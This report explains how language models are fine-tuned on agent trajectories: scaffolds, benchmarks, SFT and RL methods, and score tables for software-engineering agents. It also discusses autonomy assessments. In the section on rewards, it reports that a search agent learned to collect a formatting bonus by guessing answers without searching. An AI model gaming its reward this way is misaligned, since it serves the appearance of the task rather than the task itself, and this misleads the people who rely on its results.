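# Fine-tuning language models on agent trajectories to elicit autonomous task performance

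## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on agent trajectories?

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and writes text likely to follow it, a fragment of a word at a time. Fine-tuning means training the model further, after its main training, on a smaller set of chosen examples. This adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. In fine-tuning on agent trajectories, the examples are records of a model doing work on a computer, such as opening files, running commands and clicking through websites. Models often score much higher on tests of practical computer work afterwards, but it is much less clear what they have gained.

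In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools, seeing the result and acting again. The model only writes text, so another program, called the scaffold or harness, has to read that text, carry out the action and return the result. The harness also supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Under this definition, the model contributes understanding, planning and proposals for action, while the harness determines what the model sees, executes what it proposes, stores the state of the work and helps it recover from failures.

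### One bug, from complaint to fix

Take an invented case. A guesthouse runs a small booking program, and somebody has filed a complaint about it: for a stay from 30 December to 2 January, the program reports -362 nights. The scaffold opens the task. It writes a prompt that contains the complaint, the location of the code, a list of tools and the format for requesting them. The model then writes a thought, something like "find where the program counts nights", and after it a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognise and execute:

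`{"tool": "bash", "command": "grep -rn 'def nights' ."}`

The scaffold runs this search and appends the output, `booking/stay.py:12: def nights(arrive, leave):`. Next, the model makes a tool call to open the file. The scaffold appends the contents, and line 13 reads `return day_of_year(leave) - day_of_year(arrive)`. In its next thought, the model writes that day numbers restart at 1 in January, so the subtraction gives the wrong number of nights for any stay that crosses New Year. It then makes a tool call to replace the line with `return (leave - arrive).days`, and the scaffold edits the file and confirms the change. The model makes another call to run the program's tests, the scaffold runs them and appends `14 passed`, and the model finishes by calling `submit`.

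The model wrote the thoughts and five tool calls. The scaffold or the computer behind it produced everything else: the prompt, the search result, the contents of the file, the confirmation, and the test report. The model could act on the computer only through the scaffold. If it had left a quotation mark out of the first tool call, the scaffold would have found no command to run, and the model would have failed even though it was capable of fixing the bug.

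A trajectory is the full, ordered record of an agent's attempt at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a transcript and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. For example, an agent can end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

Real trajectories are longer than the guesthouse example. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected successful trajectories that averaged roughly 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In a simple scaffold, the trajectory is also the model's only memory of the attempt. The scaffold sends the whole history back with every turn, so token use grows quadratically, according to the notes on test runs in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench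 Verified*.

Scaffolds differ a good deal. The research group Epoch AI uses a plain loop with a command line and two editing tools, which also shows the model its remaining token budget after each turn. SWE-agent has a file viewer that shows only 100 lines at a time. Other scaffolds break the job into stages that a human designed in advance, and prompt the model separately for each. Habits that suit one scaffold may work poorly in another. These habits are scaffold conventions, and they consist of the order in which the model uses tools, the size of its steps, and when it explores, edits, tests and submits.

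### From record to training material

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example text, in this case text from trajectories. The trajectories often come from a stronger model, called the teacher model. Trainers commonly keep only the trajectories that passed a check, such as unit tests (short programs that test whether code behaves as it should). SFT on these trajectories is called rejection sampling fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself instead of learning from example text, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward. For both methods, the starting model is the model before this training, and the training scaffold is the scaffold that recorded the training trajectories.

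The guesthouse record shows where the quotation marks go in a tool call, how an agent searches before it edits and tests before it submits, and how it reasons about calendars. SFT makes all of this text more likely without separating these different kinds of lessons, so we have to test the model to find out which ones it learned.

### How an agent gets its score

The usual test in software engineering is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it, and has to change the code. It never sees the tests that decide the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of these tests failed until a programmer made the original fix, and the agent's change must make them pass. The others passed both before and after that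 fix, and must still pass after the agent's change, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. The agent's resolve rate is the share of issues for which its change passes both sets of tests.

The 500 tasks come from *SWE-bench*, in which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 issues. The best model they tested solved 1.96% of them. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the issues and removed 68.3% based on their ratings, largely because the issue was vague or the tests would reject valid fixes. One test required a warning in exact words that appear nowhere in the issue. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers estimated that 39% of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

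SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful test of frontier models. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI had already stopped reporting its own results, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models kept failing and found 59.4% of them, or about 82, materially flawed. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce an original fix, or details of an issue, from memory. A model that scores 95.0% fails only about 25 of the benchmark's 500 problems. By this report's calculation, it must therefore pass at least 57 that the reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Either it remembers details of the original fixes or the reviewers were too strict. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but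 five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning is still valid, because both versions saw the same public code in pretraining. The result is slightly harder to interpret, though, since the fine-tuned version may just be better at using a fix it remembers.

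A single resolve rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is, because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A second measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If two agents both resolve 50% of tasks on the first attempt, one might always solve the same half while the other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first agent's pass@10 would still be 50%, while the second's would be 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰). Training that made the second agent reliable would double its resolve rate without enabling it to solve any new tasks.

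Web and desktop benchmarks replace the code with a browser or an entire computer. *WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on websites that researchers host themselves, and it scores agents on whether they achieve the goal. For a purchase, Anthropic notes, this means checking that the order was placed, not just that a confirmation page appeared. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks built around ordinary desktop programs such as a spreadsheet, a mail client and an image editor. The agent receives a screenshot, replies with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and receives the next screenshot. At the end, a task-specific script inspects the resulting files and settings. People completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model that Xie and colleagues tested in early 2024 completed 12.24%.

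Grading desktop tasks is laborious because most can be done in many acceptable ways. If the task is to join two tables and the instruction doesn't mention the second header row, the grading script has to accept every sensible way of handling that row. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes repairs to more than 300 faults of this and other kinds in the lab's OSWorld benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on the repaired version, according to R&D World. The original tasks take a person about two minutes, whereas the 108 workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the same lab and its collaborators, take a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these workflows, compared with 83.5% of the short tasks. The leaderboard site Steel.dev has since listed 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but that run used modified tasks and grading, so its score is not directly comparable.

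Each of these scores measures a model and its scaffold together. SWE-bench ranks whole systems on its main leaderboard and has a separate "Bash Only" ranking for comparing language models.

### What a higher score can mean

Suppose that a model resolves 10 out of 100 issues before training on a few hundred trajectories and 30 afterward, and that the guesthouse bug is among the 20 newly resolved issues.

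The starting model may already have been able to find the flaw, and done so on some attempts, but searched the wrong files on the attempt that counted. In that case, training brought out a latent ability, one that the model had but did not show in the test as given. Or the model may have worked out the right fix but written it in a form that the scaffold could not parse, so the file was never edited. Training then taught it the tool format. It may instead have written correct tool calls and still failed because it tried to read whole files through a viewer that shows 100 lines, or submitted before running the tests. Training then taught it the conventions of one scaffold, which may not help under another. Finally, the starting model may have been unable to work out why the nights came out negative, however often it tried and whatever the scaffold, in which case the trajectories taught it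 how to trace this kind of error.

The resolve rate is 30% in every case. More than one case can be true at once, because a model that learns the format also shows any ability that the format had been blocking.

Published results have the same ambiguity. When Pan and colleagues raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%, the model also got stuck repeating one action less often. An agent that repeats itself less gets more chances to fix bugs, even if it hasn't become better at fixing them. Differences that large can arise without training. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another scaffold. Brand and Denain also found that some models were often unable to call the tools, which counted as failing the task.

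The distinction matters little to a company that wants its bugs fixed, as long as the scaffold stays the same, but it matters much more to someone who must judge what a model could do on its own. An autonomy assessment tests whether a model can carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human help. Evaluators sometimes express the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Developers' safety frameworks use these assessments to track serious risks, so a low score should reassure people only if it reflects the model's limits. If the model scored low because it mishandled the tool format, the assessment was too low, and anyone able to fine-tune it on suitable trajectories could raise the score. If training teaches the model something new, the low score was accurate for the model as tested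 but a poor forecast of what it could do after others trained it. If training only teaches the model one scaffold's conventions, the high score afterward is misleading, because the agent may do worse with other scaffolds.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2024, when it was using SWE-bench Verified as one of its measures of autonomy. GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench had varied from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, and OpenAI concluded that anyone assessing risk has to consider what outsiders might add to a model. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do, by prompting, scaffolding or training. A model's headroom is the amount its score could still rise with further elicitation. Fine-tuning on trajectories is an awkward form of elicitation because it changes the model being tested.

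The starting models have also changed, as developers increasingly train them to plan, use tools and recover from errors, as Guo and colleagues describe. The gains a 2024 model made from a few hundred trajectories may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model that already has this training can improve.

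## How is the training done, step by step?

The basic procedure has changed little since *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models to answer questions with a search engine. The questions came from HotpotQA and required several steps of searching and reasoning, but had short known answers. GPT-4 attempted them, writing a thought before each search. Chen and colleagues kept 500 trajectories that ended in the right answer, put them in one format, and trained GPT-3.5 on them. On 500 other questions, GPT-3.5's share of exactly correct answers rose from 31.4% to 39.2%.

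The whole pipeline is to collect tasks with an automatic check, sample trajectories, filter them, convert them to training text, train the model, and test it on tasks it has not trained on. Weaker models gained more in the same experiment. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, went from 14.8% to 26.2%, though the Llama models could not learn the format from 100 or 200 trajectories.

The same month, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, extended the method to six kinds of task, including online shopping, household chores in a text game and database queries. They started with 35,341 instructions and ended with 1,866 trajectories, most of them from GPT-4. For five of the six kinds, they kept only trajectories with a perfect score. Without this filter, a 7-billion-parameter model's overall score fell from 1.96 to 1.34 on the kinds of task it had trained on, and from 0.65 to 0.47 on others.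 Training only on agent data made the model worse at unfamiliar tasks, so they used a mix of 20% agent data and 80% ordinary conversation. A year later, *AgentBank* (2024) used more than 50,000 trajectories. These models are now outdated, but the same training steps are still used.

### Tasks, trajectories and filters

In software engineering, the automatic check is a test suite, and much of the work is finding tasks whose tests can be trusted. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects and kept 7,249. They dropped tasks that an agent could pass only by guessing a function's name, tasks with vague descriptions, and tasks whose original fix touched more than seven files. They also ran the tests 50 times and dropped any task whose results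 varied.

Golubev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own successful trajectories, without a teacher model. The model attempted each task ten times, and they kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, which is about 9% of the attempts by this report's calculation. Rejection sampling fine-tuning on these trajectories raised the model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%.

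Most early projects used a teacher instead, but the strongest model is not always the best teacher. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers using 8,100 command-line tasks that all four had solved, so that every student trained on the same tasks. They scored the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four teachers (69.4%) but produced the worst students. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its trajectories scored 15.5%, while one trained on trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, which itself scored only 39.3%, reached 20.6%.

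The likely reason is that Claude needed fewer steps, 3.8 per task against DeepSeek's 7.3. DeepSeek kept listing directories, reading files and checking results, and a student can copy those habits. Yang and colleagues tried removing some of DeepSeek's turns from the training signal. The student's score fell to 17.2% when they removed the turns in which DeepSeek looked at a file before acting on it, and to 19.1% when they removed as many turns at random.

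In their experiments, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 *failed* DeepSeek trajectories scored 16.1%, slightly above the student trained on Claude's 8,100 successful ones. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the same failures scored only 3.5%. So passing the tests is a rough sign that a trajectory is useful for training, and filtering by it seems to matter less for larger students.

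To convert trajectories into training data, trainers flatten each one into a single long text, mark who wrote each part, and repair or drop records with broken formatting. They also look for leaked test questions. For *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared 9 million training examples with the benchmarks they planned to report and removed 4,187. Of these, 3,321 overlapped with Terminal-Bench and came from a single synthetic dataset.

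### What the loss counts

SFT adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. If y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of a trajectory in order, the loss is

L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs only over tokens that the model wrote, and p is the probability that the model in training gives each token, given everything before it. In practice trainers divide by the number of tokens. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is close to zero, while that of a small probability is strongly negative, so the loss is largest where the model would have written something else.

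This example shortens the guesthouse repair from the previous section to three steps: a search that prints the faulty function, the edit, and the submission. The probabilities are invented, and each is the probability of a whole turn, which is the product of the probabilities of the turn's tokens.

| Part of the trajectory | Written by | Probability | Adds to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and instructions | scaffold | – | nothing (masked) |
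| Thought and search | model | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Search result | computer | – | nothing (masked) |
| Thought and edit | model | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Confirmation of the edit | scaffold | – | nothing (masked) |
| Thought and `submit` | model | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The loss is 3.10, and most of it comes from the edit. If training raises the probability of the edit to 0.5, the loss drops to 1.49. The search result adds nothing to the loss, but the model still reads it, and the edit would be far less likely without it.

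Leaving the tool outputs out of the sum is called masking. The rule in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, is to train on whatever the model chose and mask whatever the environment produced. The agent never has to write a search result, for example, because the computer supplies it. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which covers agents that query databases, the outputs are rows of data, and a model trained to predict them would memorize the contents of one database. The masked share can be large. In Chang and colleagues' SFT data, only 60.8% of the 44.5 billion tokens count towards the loss.

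Trainers can also mask the model's own mistakes. Golubev and colleagues masked every turn that caused a formatting error, so that the model would read both the error and the recovery but learn to produce only the recovery.

Masking tool outputs is popular, but the evidence that it works best is mixed. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 100 billion tokens with tool outputs masked and another with them included. After identical SFT, the masked version resolved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the other 27.5%. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) found a different result with much less data. After SFT, both versions of their 4-billion-parameter model scored about 4.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the same RL, the version that had also learned to predict tool outputs scored 7.2% and the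 other 5.6%. With 8 billion parameters, the version that predicted tool outputs was slightly worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when given 16 (27.0% against 23.6%).

Zhang and colleagues think that training on command outputs preserves the model's ability to predict what a command will do, which leaves it more alternatives to explore during RL. This is plausible, but their models were small and weak, and masking the outputs remains the safer default.

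### Learning from success and failure

Rejection sampling discards failed attempts, while RL also learns from them by making the text of the worse attempts less likely. For agents, the reward usually depends only on the outcome. It is 1 if the final state passes the tests and 0 if not.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the task may be easy. The common solution is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

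advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent tries the guesthouse bug ten times and fixes it twice. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and each failure gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in a successful attempt, with weight 2, and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in a failed one, with weight 0.5. It also limits how far a single update can move the model. Rejection sampling fine-tuning would give the successes a weight of 1 and the failures a weight of 0.

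If all ten attempts fail, or all ten succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Trainers therefore select tasks of medium difficulty. Chang and colleagues had their agent try each of their web-search questions eight times before RL. It never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%. They kept the roughly 2,200 that it solved one to three times.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups where nearly every attempt has the same result. Chang and colleagues worked out the effect when an AI judge awards partial credit. If one attempt outscores 15 others that tie, its advantage is +3.75 whether it won by a full point or by a tenth of a point, and the smaller gap may just be noise in the judging. When they dropped the division for their search agent,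 the agent did better at every matched test during training.

Trainers often add smaller rewards or penalties for form. Golubev and colleagues penalized longer attempts more heavily, so that a success on the last permitted turn earned nothing. Other rewards concern the format of tool calls, and they can backfire. Chang and colleagues at first gave their search agent a bonus for putting its answer in the required box, but removed it after the agent learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They then reduced the reward by up to half according to the share of malformed tool calls, and gave a positive reward only after at least two successful calls.

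### Why long tasks are hard to learn from

A single number grades the entire attempt, which creates the credit assignment problem. If the agent searches well, finds the right line and makes the right edit, but then breaks another file just before submitting, the tests fail, and the advantage of −0.5 applies to the good search as much as to the mistake. With enough attempts these errors average out, because good searches appear more often among the successes. But an attempt can run to a hundred tool calls and needs its own sandboxed computer and test run, so collecting a large enough sample takes a lot of compute.

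Golubev and colleagues list possible remedies: rewards for partial progress, a second model that estimates the value of each step, and several attempts that branch off from the same midpoint. They also warn against discarding attempts that overflow the model's context window, as trainers sometimes do. In many of these attempts the agent was stuck in a loop, and if training never penalizes loops, they can become more common.

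Another way out is to have a teacher grade every token. In on-policy distillation, the student makes the attempt and a teacher model reads along. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the advantage of each token as

log p(teacher) − log p(student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or about +1.1. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is about −1.4. Because each token gets its own advantage, training can make a premature `submit` less likely without also making the earlier search less likely. This stage doesn't require a test suite, but the quality of the student's guidance is limited by the teacher's competence.

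### What each method can add

SFT on a teacher's trajectories can show the student actions it would almost never take by itself. But the student trains on situations the teacher got into, which may not include the problems the student typically creates for itself. Yang and colleagues also show that a very capable teacher can be too terse to learn from.

Self-training by rejection sampling trains a model only on its own successful attempts, so a task it never solves contributes no example. The method can still make the model's better behavior more consistent. Golubev and colleagues gained nine points this way with a starting model that often wrote badly formatted commands.

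RL also learns nothing from a task when every attempt in the group fails. But it repeats the cycle with the improved model, which can then solve some tasks that were previously too hard. Rejection sampling fine-tuning brought Golubev and colleagues' model to 20.5%, and RL then raised it to 39.0%. Pass@10 rose as well, from 31.0% in the starting model to 43.0% after fine-tuning and 58.4% after RL, so the model didn't only become more reliable on tasks it could already solve within ten attempts. This doesn't prove that RL created new abilities, because learning to write commands properly would also raise pass@10.

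### Training before the fine-tuning

Since about 2025, developers have also used agent data earlier, in mid-training. This is a large stage between pretraining, in which a model learns from general text, and fine-tuning. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that this earlier training is needed because fine-tuning can only build on what the base model has already learned, and ordinary code shows finished files without the cycle of acting and seeing the result.

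Singhal and colleagues, at NVIDIA, published a full mid-training recipe. They train on up to 500 billion tokens, in sequences long enough to hold a whole software project. About 41% of the data is proposed code changes with the related issues and surrounding code, 20% is whole projects, and 20% is pretraining data replayed to prevent forgetting. Agent trajectories make up only 10%, but there are still more than a million of them, from over ten scaffolds. In a smaller run, most of the improvement came from the trajectories. After identical SFT, mid-training without trajectories raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.7% to 60.5%, and mid-training with them raised it to 63.5%.

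On a larger model, 280 billion tokens of mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score by only 1.4 points, which is within the noise for single runs. The score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, rose from 11.7% to 15.7%. Mid-training practice varies too. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes mid-training on trajectories from five scaffolds without any masking.

This matters for anyone who fine-tunes such a model later. Its "starting model" may already have read a million trajectories.

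### Current recipes

Published recipes now chain these methods together.

| Recipe | Order of stages |
|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, 2025 | rejection sampling fine-tuning → RL → RL with longer attempts |
| Chang and colleagues, 2026 | SFT → RL on reasoning → coding → following instructions → general tool use → coding agent → search agent → human preferences |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026 (the larger model, Super) | pretraining → mid-training → SFT → RL → separate specialist teachers → on-policy distillation into one model |

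SFT comes before RL in all three because RL needs some successes to start from, and a model that cannot format a tool call has none. Chang and colleagues order their RL stages mainly by how easily the model could game the reward. Mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, come early. The last stage uses a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. This kind of reward is easier to exploit, so they train against it only briefly.

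When stages are trained in sequence, each one can undo the gains from earlier ones. Chang and colleagues' coding-agent stage raised the model's SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model scored 65.6% again. NVIDIA's recipe addresses this by training specialists in parallel from one checkpoint, then distilling them into a single student. One of the specialists is an agent that practises on live terminal, software and search tasks for up to two hours per attempt.

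SFT also affects the results of later RL, and a good score after SFT doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Singhal and colleagues report that very long SFT can reduce what a model gains from RL. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of SFT on RL with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can zoom in or run code. They made three SFT datasets of equal size. The tool-using trajectories had one tool call in the first dataset, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. After SFT, they applied identical RL, which rewarded only correct answers.

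All three models ended with similar accuracy, between 66% and 68%. But the model that had seen single calls was using tools in about 75% of its attempts by the end of RL, the middle one in about 20%, and the one that had seen the most tool calls in under 10%. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of RL. If I is the share of attempts that use a tool, C the success rate of those attempts and D the success rate of the rest, then I changes at the rate

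I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

RL therefore increases tool use only if tool use raises the reward. After SFT on the tool-heavy data, the model answered 43% of questions correctly with tools available and 64% without them, so avoiding the tools was likely to lead to higher reward.

The tool-heavy trajectories also contained less reasoning before each call, averaging 161 tokens against 623 in the single-call set. Hu and colleagues kept only those with the most reasoning, about a quarter of the data by length, and repeated them to keep total training about the same. After RL, the model trained on this subset beat the original on all five benchmarks. The experiment used one small model and short tasks, so the result may not carry over to software agents that work for hours.

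## How much does it raise scores in software engineering?

At the end of 2024, fine-tuning on 491 trajectories raised the score of an open model with 32 billion parameters from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The best fine-tuned models of about that size now score between 61% and 64%. More and better trajectories explain part of the rise, but the starting models and the teacher models also improved a great deal.

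### SWE-Gym

The 2024 result comes from Pan and colleagues, whose main problem was finding tasks that a program could check. GitHub has plenty of bug reports with known fixes, but to test a new fix, a trainer has to install the project as it stood when somebody filed the report, along with the versions of other software it needed then. Pan and colleagues collected 64,689 issues from 358 popular Python projects but built working environments for only 11 of those projects. They worked out the dependencies from configuration files and documentation, and kept a task only if the original fix passed more tests than the code before it. The resulting SWE-Gym dataset has 2,438 tasks and took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time to build. Nearly a third of the tasks come from pandas, a data-analysis library, and none from the projects in SWE-bench.

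GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks in OpenHands, a scaffold that provides a command line and a file editor and leaves the planning to the model. Pan and colleagues kept 491 successful trajectories covering 294 tasks, and they lacked the computing budget to sample more. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler issues.

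| Model size | Verified, before → after | Lite, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.8% → 10.6% | 1.0% → 10.0% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% → 16.4% | 2.7% → 12.7% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% → 20.6% | 3.0% → 15.3% |

For the largest model, the gain on Verified comes to 68 more issues out of 500, by this report's calculation.

Pan and colleagues also trained a verifier, a second model that picks the best of several attempts without seeing the hidden tests. It was another copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They showed it whole trajectories, half of them successful, and trained it to answer yes or no to whether the agent had solved the issue. The score of an attempt is

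p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

and the system submits the attempt with the highest score. With 16 attempts per issue, the agent solved 42.8% of Verified at least once, and the verifier's choice was correct on 32.0%. By this report's calculation, the verifier captured about half of what a perfect judge would have gained. The 32.0% should not be set beside single-attempt scores, since it costs 16 times as many attempts.

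The verifier's training data had to include trajectories from the agent it would judge. When Pan and colleagues trained it only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, the success rate of the solutions it chose levelled off at around 22%, barely better than a single attempt.

Training the agent on its own successes lowered its score. The fine-tuned model attempted each SWE-Gym task six times under OpenHands and produced 868 successful trajectories. Pan and colleagues trained the original 32-billion-parameter model on these and the teachers' 491, and the score on Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

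Self-training worked better with MoatlessTools, a scaffold that leads the model through stages fixed in advance. After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.0% to 10.0% on Lite. The larger model went from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two issues out of 300, so self-training meaningfully helped only the smaller model.

Pan and colleagues had expected self-training to be easier under MoatlessTools because the tasks are shorter and the untrained models already succeed more often (19.0% for the larger model, against 3.0% under OpenHands). They also limited each task to two successful trajectories there, because easy tasks would otherwise make up most of the training data. They did not test which of these differences mattered. Self-training failed under OpenHands, but Golubev and colleagues later gained nine points by training a 72-billion-parameter model on its own successes.

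### From hundreds of trajectories to hundreds of thousands

Building environments by hand was too slow, so later projects found faster methods. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of work. They first installed a current version of each project and then added bugs to it, for example by having a language model rewrite a function, deleting a condition, or undoing an old improvement. Each change that made a passing test fail became a task, and a language model wrote the bug report. They made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 40.2% after they trained it on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

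In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agents to build the tasks. One agent installs the project, another writes tests and a third writes the problem description. The team started with 6 million pull requests (proposed code changes) and ended with 100,000 tasks from 5,200 projects, a dataset called Scale-SWE. Four doctoral students checked a random 100 of these tasks and judged 94 valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 71,498 successful trajectories on a quarter of the tasks. Training on these trajectories raised the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, from 22.0% to 64.0%.

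Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, collected most of their trajectories without environments for running code. For these, the teacher model could read and edit files but could not run the project's code, so they could use pull requests from projects that nobody had managed to install. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 300,000 of these trajectories and then on 13,200 in which the teacher could run tests. The model scored 62.2%, compared with 55.7% when trained on the 13,200 alone, so the first stage added 6.5 points.

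The same NVIDIA group then went beyond Python in *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), recording 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages with two teachers and two scaffolds. *SWE-Lego* (2026) used 18,000 checked trajectories on a mixture of real and artificial tasks.

The table lists single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified. The figures for R2E-Gym, Skywork-SWE, DeepSWE, SERA and OpenSWE come from comparisons by Ahmad, Ludwig, Zhao and their colleagues. A dash marks a detail missing from those comparisons.

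| Project | Tasks | Trajectories | Starting model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 2024 | 2,438 real, 11 projects | 491 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OpenHands | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym, 2025 | 4,600 synthetic, 10 projects | 3,300 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | R2E-Gym | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith, 2025 | 50,000 mostly synthetic, 128 projects | 5,016 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
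| Skywork-SWE, 2025 | – | – | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OpenHands | 38.0% |
| DeepSWE, 2025 | – | own attempts (RL) | Qwen3-32B | OpenHands | 42.2% |
| SWE-rebench, 2025 | 7,249 real | 6,548 of its own, then RL | Qwen2.5-72B | – | 39.0% |
| SWE-Lego, 2026 | 32,000 real and synthetic | 18,000 | Qwen3-32B | OpenHands | 52.6% |
| SERA, 2026 | – | – | Qwen3-32B | SWE-agent | 54.2% |
| Scale-SWE, 2026 | 100,000 real, 5,200 projects | 71,498 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | OpenHands | 64.0% |
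| OpenSWE, 2026 | 45,000 environments, 12,800 projects | – | Qwen2.5-32B | SWE-agent | 62.4% |
| SWE-HERO, 2026 | 150,000 without execution, 13,000 with | 313,000 (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OpenHands | 62.2% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, 2026 | 20,000 real, nine languages | 207,489 (MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B) | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | SWE-agent | 61.7% |

The last four rows are effectively tied. By this report's calculation, a score near 62% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points. Scores for the same model also differ between papers. Ahmad and colleagues ran the Scale-SWE model in their own setup and got 59.2% instead of 64.0%. Skywork-SWE is listed at 38.0% by both Ahmad and colleagues and Ludwig and colleagues, but at 47.9% by Zhao and colleagues.

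The table also doesn't show that RL is necessary at this scale. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with SFT and then RL. Ludwig and colleagues list the resulting model's score as 61.4%, about the same as their own model reached with SFT alone.

### What more data buys

Pan and colleagues found that scores were still rising when they ran out of trajectories at 491. Returns diminish with larger datasets. Ludwig and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on trajectories from increasing numbers of pull requests, and its score rose from 42.1% with 4,000 to 49.1% with 150,000. By this report's calculation, that is an average of about 1.3 points per doubling of the data, with the largest gains from the early doublings.

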